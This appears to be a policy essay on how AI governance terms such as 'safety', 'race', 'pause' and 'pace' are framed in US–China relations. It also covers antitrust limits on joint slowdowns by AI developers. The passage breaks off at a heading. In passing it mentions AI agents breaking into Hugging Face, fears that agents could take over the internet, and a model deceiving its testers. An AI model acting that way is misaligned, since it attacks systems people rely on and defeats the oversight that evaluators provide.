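In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security usually means protection from attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a translator has to choose between them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article in The Wire China mentions the "AI security oversight system" that Chinese leaders proposed in 2024 and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025. An American reading the English names might expect the oversight system to guard the state against enemies and the association to study faulty models, but both Chinese names use *anquan*, which does not support that distinction.

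Two Western governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). English speakers could reasonably read both changes as a retreat from part of the old agenda. A Chinese reader could miss the British change, because *anquan* can translate both "safety" and "security".

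The American change is also a weaker guide to the work than it seems. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, with a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Most researchers would call this a safety test. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites the result as part of its case for keeping the United States ahead, so a Chinese developer may see the safety finding as part of that competition. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explicitly linked safety to competition when he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

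Researchers who share a language also differ in how they frame AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish people who fear that AGI could cause a catastrophe, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars who emphasise present harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured part of this divide by using language models to help classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers on safety, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of those on ethics. Errors in the automated classification are unlikely to explain so large a gap. When a developer promises a civil rights group that it will put safety first, it may mean testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, while the group expects work on discrimination.

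In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues recommended presenting safety research as security research, to make clear that an insecure system is not a capable one and to win more space at conferences. Safety researchers seem not to have needed the new label. Silva found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time it had overtaken ethics.

### Race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes talk of a race from an actual race and examines the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters because talk of a race could do damage even if one of the supposed competitors were not racing.

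By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and with Loke he argued that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would need.

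People in Washington use the word mainly to argue against regulation. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result as a "regulation sacrifice" and finds a similar pattern in Beijing.

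Chinese listeners hear the word "race" as a statement of intent. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with a line about a race "to achieve global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American China specialist who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference at about that time, reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which each country takes the other's defensive measures as a threat and responds in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

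The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly quotations and anecdotes. American restrictions on chips since 2022 would also give China a reason to compete, whatever words American officials used. None of these writers separates the effect of the language from that of the restrictions.

Those who believe the contest is real also have evidence. Anthropic's *2028* notes that China's government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its army already uses commercial models. Anthropic fears automated repression and wants democracies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count the sprint for AGI as one of five races with China and think the United States is in a more precarious position in the other four. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence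 Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

Much of the disagreement arises because the word "race" suggests two different claims. There is good evidence that China is competing for leadership in AI, but much weaker evidence that its government is rushing to build AGI in the hope of a decisive advantage. Anthropic, like Arbel and Tokson, warns that the word can falsely suggest a finish line. But its essay also uses the phrase "race for global AI leadership", and Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having.

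Arbel and Tokson disagree with Anthropic about how long a lead would last. They think AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last long. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. Anthropic replies in effect that computing power leaks much less, and that a country with more of it can run more experiments and so discover better methods. Arbel and Tokson concede that AI able to improve itself might make a lead durable, although they expect diminishing returns. This concession matters more now that AI systems have begun to take over work on their own successors.

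Anthropic and the critics of race language agree that a close race is bad for safety. The critics want to reduce the rivalry so that both countries can be more cautious, while Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead because it thinks talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. A Chinese official is unlikely to find "contest" more reassuring than "race" if it comes with the same proposals for tighter chip controls.

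### Pause, slow and pace

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a narrower pause than many people understood. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and stated that this was not a pause on AI development in general. It said the pause should be public, verifiable and common to all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange a pause quickly. A laboratory could have complied while still improving smaller models and selling its existing ones.

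But a listener can't tell from the word "pause" who would stop, or what they would stop doing. Vice President Vance imagined the United States pausing alone to focus on safety, and warned that Americans could then "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). He was objecting to a unilateral pause, which the letter had not proposed.

"Slow" is less absolute but still unwelcome to companies. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning it, because people may hold mixed views. But its questions about slowing cover AI development as a whole, while its questions about bans cover AI smarter than humans, very large data centers and sentient machines. Any gap between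 the two scores could therefore reflect what respondents want to restrict as much as how strictly they want to restrict it.

By 2026 the favored word was "pace". EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that more than 1,100 AI workers from nearly a dozen firms urged the United States to support international tools to "deliberately pace" development. The word can refer to very different policies, so an investor can take it to mean that development continues as usual, while a campaigner can take it to mean a limit on speed. Amodei's version lets training continue, while OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of its August announcement of a two-week pause in some training. Arbel and Tokson list "measured pacing of frontier development" among the policies that become thinkable without the race metaphor.

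The word's broad meaning may have made it easier to endorse. Developers that had not paused in 2023 endorsed a slower pace in 2026. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given them new reasons to want more time, so the change of word may explain little of the shift.

### What framing does to public support

The most direct experiment was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated two policies: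 more investment in military AI, even if it worsened the arms race, and cooperation with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much. The appeal to common humanity, which resembles the language many advocates of cooperation prefer, had little effect. Since both warnings mentioned catastrophic war, the difference in their effects may come from the quotations or the men quoted. The experiment also cannot show how the phrase "arms race" affects people, because every respondent had read it.

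Respondents who had not read an article saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation. Across the whole sample, the correlation between support for the two policies was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Respondents who had read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. This suggests that a message in favor of restraint has to explain the harm rivalry would do, since many people will otherwise support both.

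Newer evidence suggests that describing a real incident persuades people more than citing famous names. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious reports on two rounds of focus groups. The first script referred to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants regarded the future dangers as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced those references with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of, and they report a "sizable persuasive effect". However, focus groups are small, and some of the effect may have come from removing three men whom participants distrusted rather than from adding the incident.

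Race language can also weaken people's caution in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomized online experiment that reminded Chinese internet users of competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private domestic companies. The experiment did not measure views on limiting AI development.

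Poll results about the AI race depend heavily on whether respondents have to choose between leadership and safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, and concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's picture of a race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made American voters choose in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Both results can be true, because a person may value leadership highly and value safety more. A politician can therefore mislead an audience by citing only RAND to show that voters want to win, or only Change Research to show that they want restraint.

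Party affiliation also affects how listeners interpret a message. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans considered it important for the United States to be the AI leader, compared with 34% of Democrats. In another poll, reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), support for guardrails exceeded concern about beating China, but the poll's sponsor, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, had an interest in the result.

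All these studies concern members of the public. Officials and executives would negotiate a slowdown, and they know more about the subject and have more at stake, so a frame that influences voters may have no effect on them.

### Shared glossaries and new metaphors

The simplest remedy is to agree on definitions. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing produced a bilateral AI glossary as part of a long-running dialogue. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that this kind of cooperation survived a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not, but that the research rarely reaches policymakers. Negotiators can learn from a glossary that *anquan* has two English meanings, but a glossary doesn't help when speakers know the usual meaning of a word and prefer their own, as Bessent did when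 he equated safety with American standards.

Translating whole documents has a similar limit. OpenAI published its charter in Chinese as well as English, and Duettmann and colleagues praised the charter as a signal of cooperation. Because the charter defines AGI, Chinese readers do not have to rely on what the Chinese term suggests. But its promise to assist a "value-aligned" project that "comes close" to AGI is as unclear in Chinese as in English.

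Other people have tried to replace the metaphor of a race. Duettmann and colleagues suggested presenting AI as a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but doubted that this could outweigh the incentives to compete. GovAI's result for the Hawking article partly supports their doubt. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, industries and publics in the United States and China understand the two countries' relationship. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao describes safety as one of the few areas where they can still work together.

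Arbel and Tokson propose a smaller change, which keeps American leadership as the goal but defines it as making AI that is more useful, capable, reliable and safe. American officials may find this easier to accept than an appeal to humanity, since they would not have to give up competing. It is less likely to reassure Beijing, which would still hear that the United States means to lead. Nobody appears to have tested the phrase on either audience.

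### When vagueness helps

Some texts gain support because their wording can be read in several ways. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on "capacity-building" in AI, according to a Chinese account from East View Press. The Foresight workshop had recommended this kind of language, which describes a social good without mentioning individual rights. A poor country could read "capacity-building" as a promise of help, a rich one as a modest training programme, and China as recognition of its role.

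Wang (2026) describes an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails" as one of the few concrete results of President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The word avoids both "pause", which Vance had associated with surrender, and "safety", which the Commerce Department had removed from an institute's name the year before. It could also cause a serious misunderstanding. Chinese regulators require models to respect political red lines and could count those rules as guardrails, whereas the American AI Action Plan objects to the self-censorship they produce.

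This looseness does little harm while the next step is another meeting. The two governments can find out what each means by a guardrail before either has given anything up, and an early quarrel over definitions might have prevented the meeting. It does more harm once someone has to act. If two developers agree to "pace" their work and one of them stops a training run, it may discover that the other meant only more testing. It will probably feel cheated, even though the other did what it thought it had promised, and the next proposal will meet more suspicion.

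OpenAI and Microsoft had money at stake and replaced the vague word "AGI" with a profit figure. Accountants can check profits far more easily than anyone can check whether a machine outperforms people at most work. But profit doesn't measure what a machine can do, so a government that borrowed their test would learn when AI had become very profitable, which could be long before or long after it became dangerous.

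## Competition law and what companies may say to each other

Developers that wanted to replace a vague word like "pace" with dates and thresholds would have to discuss those details with each other. In the United States, that conversation can become evidence in a lawsuit. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree on, because customers benefit when companies try to outdo each other. A developer therefore takes a legal risk by telling a rival what would make it slow down that it would not take by telling a government.

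### Agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Two companies that run a joint laboratory, for example, may give up some independence but bring out a better product than either could have made alone. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, or in themselves. If rivals fix prices or divide up customers, a court condemns the agreement without asking why they made it.

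Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule as well. When all the makers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers compete for what is left, and the price rises much as it would if the makers had agreed to fix it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits because they are so likely to harm competition.

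A slowdown in AI development is less obviously a limit on output, since customers could keep using existing models. But Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that rivals who paused together would be agreeing to hold back new products, so customers would go without better models they could otherwise have bought. Customers of a developer that slowed down alone could switch to a faster rival, but they would not have that option if all the leading developers slowed down together. This lack of alternatives makes a joint slowdown safer for a company than a solitary one, and it is also the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

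The choice of rule could decide a case. Under the per se rule, evidence that a model was dangerous would be irrelevant, and the developers could dispute little except whether they had agreed at all. Citing *NCAA* wouldn't help them much. The Court set the per se rule aside in that case because college teams must agree on some rules to have a competition to sell, but AI developers can sell their products without agreeing on anything. Even then, the Court struck down the football restrictions after weighing their effects.

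### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended a rule in its ethics code that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains, the Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition produces better outcomes, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

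The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for a joint slowdown. The engineers feared that low bids would lead to careless designs, and Askell and colleagues described AI companies that cut spending on safety because their rivals might do so first. If a developer candidly explained that it needs a common limit because competition is making its industry unsafe, it would be giving a court the justification that the Supreme Court rejected.

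Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from engineering. AI's risks are catastrophic and widely spread, and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the difference may be mainly one of scale.

Antitrust officials might be reluctant too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. One replied that weighing lost competition against other public benefits arguably contradicts the engineers' case and is beyond the agencies' expertise. This expert also feared that agencies that accepted safety as a reason would then have to consider many other social goals. The Chamber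 did not name the experts or count their answers, so this is better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how many hold each view.

Cooperation between developers is easier to defend under competition law if they can show that it gives customers a better product. Shared safety tests might do that, because customers want models that don't fail or misbehave, but a pause offers customers little while it lasts.

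### A pause in three versions

Felstead considers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 scheme the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the danger had been investigated and reduced and the models met defined safety thresholds.

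Suppose Lab A's new model fails a test because it could help someone build a biological weapon, and Lab B is training a similar model. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a scheme in which developers would pause in such a case. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, and finds that the antitrust risk of a pause depends on how firmly the developers commit to it.

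In the voluntary version, Lab A stops work and announces the failure, and Lab B decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here because neither company has promised the other anything, but that also means Lab A has no assurance that Lab B will stop.

A formal agreement would remove much of that uncertainty. Both labs would have promised to stop after a failed test, so Lab B would have to halt its own model if Lab A reported one. Felstead thinks such an agreement would raise the legal risk significantly. A court could treat it as a "naked" restriction, one that does nothing except limit competition, and condemn it per se.

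The labs could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell them when to pause. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, but he notes that one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. American courts have sometimes inferred a conspiracy from separate contracts with one central company when each signatory knew that its rivals were signing too. Before signing, Lab B would want to know that its rivals were also signing.

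Each feature that would make a pause work would therefore also help a plaintiff. Felstead names four: commitment, notice, verification and consequences for cheating.

| Feature | What a cautious rival learns from it | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The others have promised to stop | Competitors promised each other to limit what they sell |
| Notice | When and why each pause begins | Competitors exchanged messages about their product plans |
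| Verification | Nobody is cheating | Each company relied on the others to hold back |
| Penalties | Cheating would not pay | Each company might otherwise have gone faster |

This overlap is hard to remove by better drafting, because in both a safety pause and a price-fixing cartel, each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Both therefore need monitoring and punishment, and a judge who knows how cartels work would recognise these features in a well-designed pause.

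OpenAI's charter shows how making a promise more useful can also make it unlawful. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines the company's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its assistance, and the charter foresees "case-by-case agreements" to settle the details. If the two companies made such an agreement, a court might find that they had restricted output together. For now, the promise is too vague to be easily challenged in court.

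### Six days in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make them safer.

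Amodei wanted every frontier developer to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, who would check safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could admit evaluators without legal risk under section 1 because it was acting alone. Amodei called some of the coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.

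Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives Amodei's request in more detail. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals.

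Two days later, Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company was already working with its rivals. The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that this work had been under way for several weeks.

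On September 18, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses).

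### How public statements became evidence

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied on press reports and public statements by named executives, and had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They allege in the complaint that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance.

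The plaintiffs interpret Amodei's remark about a waiver differently. He had asked the government to remove a legal obstacle, and they cite the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They argue that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act. They also cite Altman's statement, which may have reassured people who wanted quick action on safety, as proof of intent, because OpenAI went ahead after a rival had publicly identified the risk.

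According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They have little need to after the engineers' case, because a sincere belief that competition is dangerous would not necessarily excuse the agreement. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, shares the fear that AI could escape human control and "kill us all", but he objects to leaving safety to private agreements between the companies that profit from the technology. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

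Plaintiffs would probably find the agreement the hardest element to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in section 1 cases to present facts that suggest an agreement, since companies can behave alike without making one. Public support for an essay isn't obviously a promise to do anything. Amodei's proposal set no speed, date or threshold, so a court would struggle to say what the others had accepted. This vagueness helps the companies' defense, though it also makes "pace" a poor basis for cooperation.

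Lehane's confirmation may be more damaging, because it shows that the companies were in contact before Amodei published his essay. But the contact could have concerned safety tests, which are easier to defend than limits on speed. To collect damages, subscribers would also have to show what the slowdown cost them by comparing the models they received with models that the companies never built.

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling by early December. Even a weak complaint could affect what executives say. A cautious lawyer might now tell a chief executive not to welcome a rival's safety proposal in public, which would deprive governments and evaluators of one of their few ways to learn which developers might slow down together.

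### What companies leave unsaid

A company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a case even if they expect to win it. Felstead mentions years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials choose not to. If ten million subscribers persuaded a jury that a joint slowdown had made a service worth $2 a month less to each of them for a year, their losses would be $240 million, and the companies would owe triple that, $720 million. A lawyer who feared such damages might advise against a joint pause, and against talking to rivals to find out whether they wanted one.

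Developers may already cooperate less because of this fear. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise that covered only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because these would attract regulators' attention. They might also have been protecting trade secrets, so the exercise is only weak evidence of the law's influence.

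He would like developers to cooperate more closely by testing each other's models, reporting near misses, exchanging methods, sharing computing power for safety tests and setting technical standards. Much of this may already be lawful. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One of the Chamber's contributors likewise thought a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns within current law.

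The legal risk of a conversation between rivals depends largely on what they discuss. A developer could probably tell a rival how it discovered that a model was deceiving its testers, because the rival could use the method to make its own product safer. Saying when it planned to release the model would be riskier, because rivals that know each other's release dates can slow down together without making a formal promise.

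This difference may reconcile Amodei's position with Altman's. OpenAI could begin work on shared tests without an exemption, as Altman said, but discussing how fast each company should improve its models might still require the waiver Amodei wanted. Neither man made the distinction clear enough to prevent the plaintiffs from combining both men's statements into one story.

### The case against an exemption

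Some senators were trying to protect AI companies' discussions before Amodei asked for a waiver. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. But on September 18 the subscribers said that Congress had still not enacted one, and the companies' requests had begun to meet strong resistance.

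Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. In October the Trump administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The president had already rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

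Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their accusation is part of the wider dispute about regulatory capture, but an exemption carries a particular danger because it could let companies choose their own limits, which officials would set under a regulation. Companies might slow down where competition is expensive and continue where it is profitable. One of the Chamber's contributors recalled a long history of industries justifying anticompetitive standards on safety grounds. Another argued that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and preferred regulation that applies before harm occurs.

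Felstead agrees with part of this criticism. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, and he notes signs of concentration throughout the industry, including RAND's view that the market for foundation models has features of a natural monopoly. He argues for a narrow mechanism with conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. It is unclear how far the companies would accept such conditions. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver", while Law360's October article describes a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The two phrases may refer to different requests, or supporters and opponents may be describing the same request differently.

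The combination that made Ferguson suspicious also has an innocent explanation. Legislation takes time, so a company that sincerely wanted binding rules might also want permission to coordinate until they took effect. But companies that wanted to compete less would make the same two requests. The companies could make the two motives easier to tell apart by asking for an exemption that expires when a binding rule takes effect. If they still wanted to set limits among themselves after that date, Ferguson would have a much stronger case.

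### Guidance, safe harbors and legal duties

The proposed remedies protect different kinds of conduct, and several would leave companies open to lawsuits like *Buist*.

| Remedy | What it would cover | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| New federal guidance | Types of cooperation that the agencies describe | Subscribers, state attorneys general and, in principle, the agencies |
| Business review letter | One plan that companies submit to the Justice Department | Subscribers and state attorneys general |
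| Amended research law | Pauses linked to a demonstrated risk | Anyone harmed, but for lower damages and under the rule of reason |
| Exemption for sharing information | Warnings and safety research | Nobody under antitrust law, if companies stay within the exemption |
| Legal duty to pause | The pause itself | Nobody under section 1, if companies do only what the duty requires |

The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, so he may be more open to new guidance than his doubts about an exemption suggest.

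In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on such collaborations. According to Felstead, several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. He would like new guidelines to state when an arrangement to pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of automatically condemned. Companies could then design a plan around the published conditions without first discussing with each other how much legal risk they would tolerate.

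The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors most often argued that agencies should offer guidance and Congress should not create an exemption. One preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That flexibility would worry a developer deciding whether to join a multi-year pause. The 2024 withdrawal shows that agencies can rescind their advice while companies are still relying on it.

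Companies can get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they propose to do, and the department tells them how it would apply antitrust law to the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. This procedure would help with the problem of unclear promises, because the companies would have to write down the triggers, the notices and the conditions for starting work again. Officials could then ask for changes before anyone acted on the plan.

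Felstead considers the procedure more burdensome than general guidance. One of the Chamber's contributors asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wanted to have more confidence in today's agencies. A slow answer would be of little use to companies that had just found a dangerous capability, so they would need to get a standing plan approved before a model failed a test. They could sensibly submit the shared auditor from Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If the auditor told the other developers only that they had to pause, without disclosing the failing company's product plans, the companies would exchange less of the information that worries antitrust officials. But the letter would not remove the objection that one company's failure stops another's product.

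Congress could build a stronger safe harbor from existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. Joint safety tests could fit the act's broad definition of a joint venture, but the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes allowing restrictions that companies can show would reduce a risk, through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process. Letting companies slow research would depart from the law's original purpose, because its supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology.

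The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers another model. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead thinks it may already cover some research that AI developers would like to share, but he recommends an explicit exemption for risks from frontier models. Such an exemption would help developers warn each other but would not cover agreements on how to respond, which carry the greatest legal risk.

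A legal duty to stop would remove the need for an agreement between companies. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead considers plainly different from joining a conspiracy. Lab B would no longer have to ask Lab A whether it intended to pause, because the government would enforce the same requirement on both. Legislators would still have to choose the threshold, and companies could still try to weaken it.

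The accord that six AI firms signed at the White House in September does not create such a duty, because it is voluntary. In June, Felstead saw no sign that a statute was imminent. In November, Amodei published an outline for one, with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development and on AI systems' ability to improve themselves. He described Anthropic's own first steps towards this framework as voluntary and unilateral, and such conduct falls outside section 1.

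American remedies would not protect developers from competition law elsewhere. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The EU has said, in a passage Felstead quotes, that research cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Two developers with different methods of testing models could make that case for a joint laboratory. A joint slowdown would be harder to defend, because they would have to argue that delaying a technology promotes progress.

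## Secrets, redactions and outside evaluators

Developers would withhold much of their evidence even if competition law let them discuss a slowdown freely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Governments and evaluators also keep some information secret.

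| Secret | Who holds it | Why they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing budgets, forecasts | Developers | Rivals could copy them |
| Gaps in security and monitoring | Developers, and evaluators who find the gaps | Attackers could use them |
| Intelligence on foreign laboratories, knowledge about weapons | Governments | Disclosure is a crime and could expose sources |
| Anything learned under a confidentiality agreement | Evaluators, employees, business partners | A breach could end their access or bring a lawsuit |

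These secrets can stop an actor from explaining a real constraint. Suppose a ministry refuses to back a slowdown because its spies have found that a foreign laboratory is further ahead than previously thought. The ministry can't tell Lab A this without endangering the spies, so Lab A may conclude that the ministry simply dislikes regulation.

Evaluators face a similar difficulty. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These researchers could discover a danger in the model and be unable to warn another company that was about to train a similar one.

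Evidence is most awkward to share when it both proves a danger and helps rivals. A developer can best show that AI is speeding up its research by describing which work has become faster and how, but a competitor could use that description to speed up its own research. Anthropic and METR ran into this problem in 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

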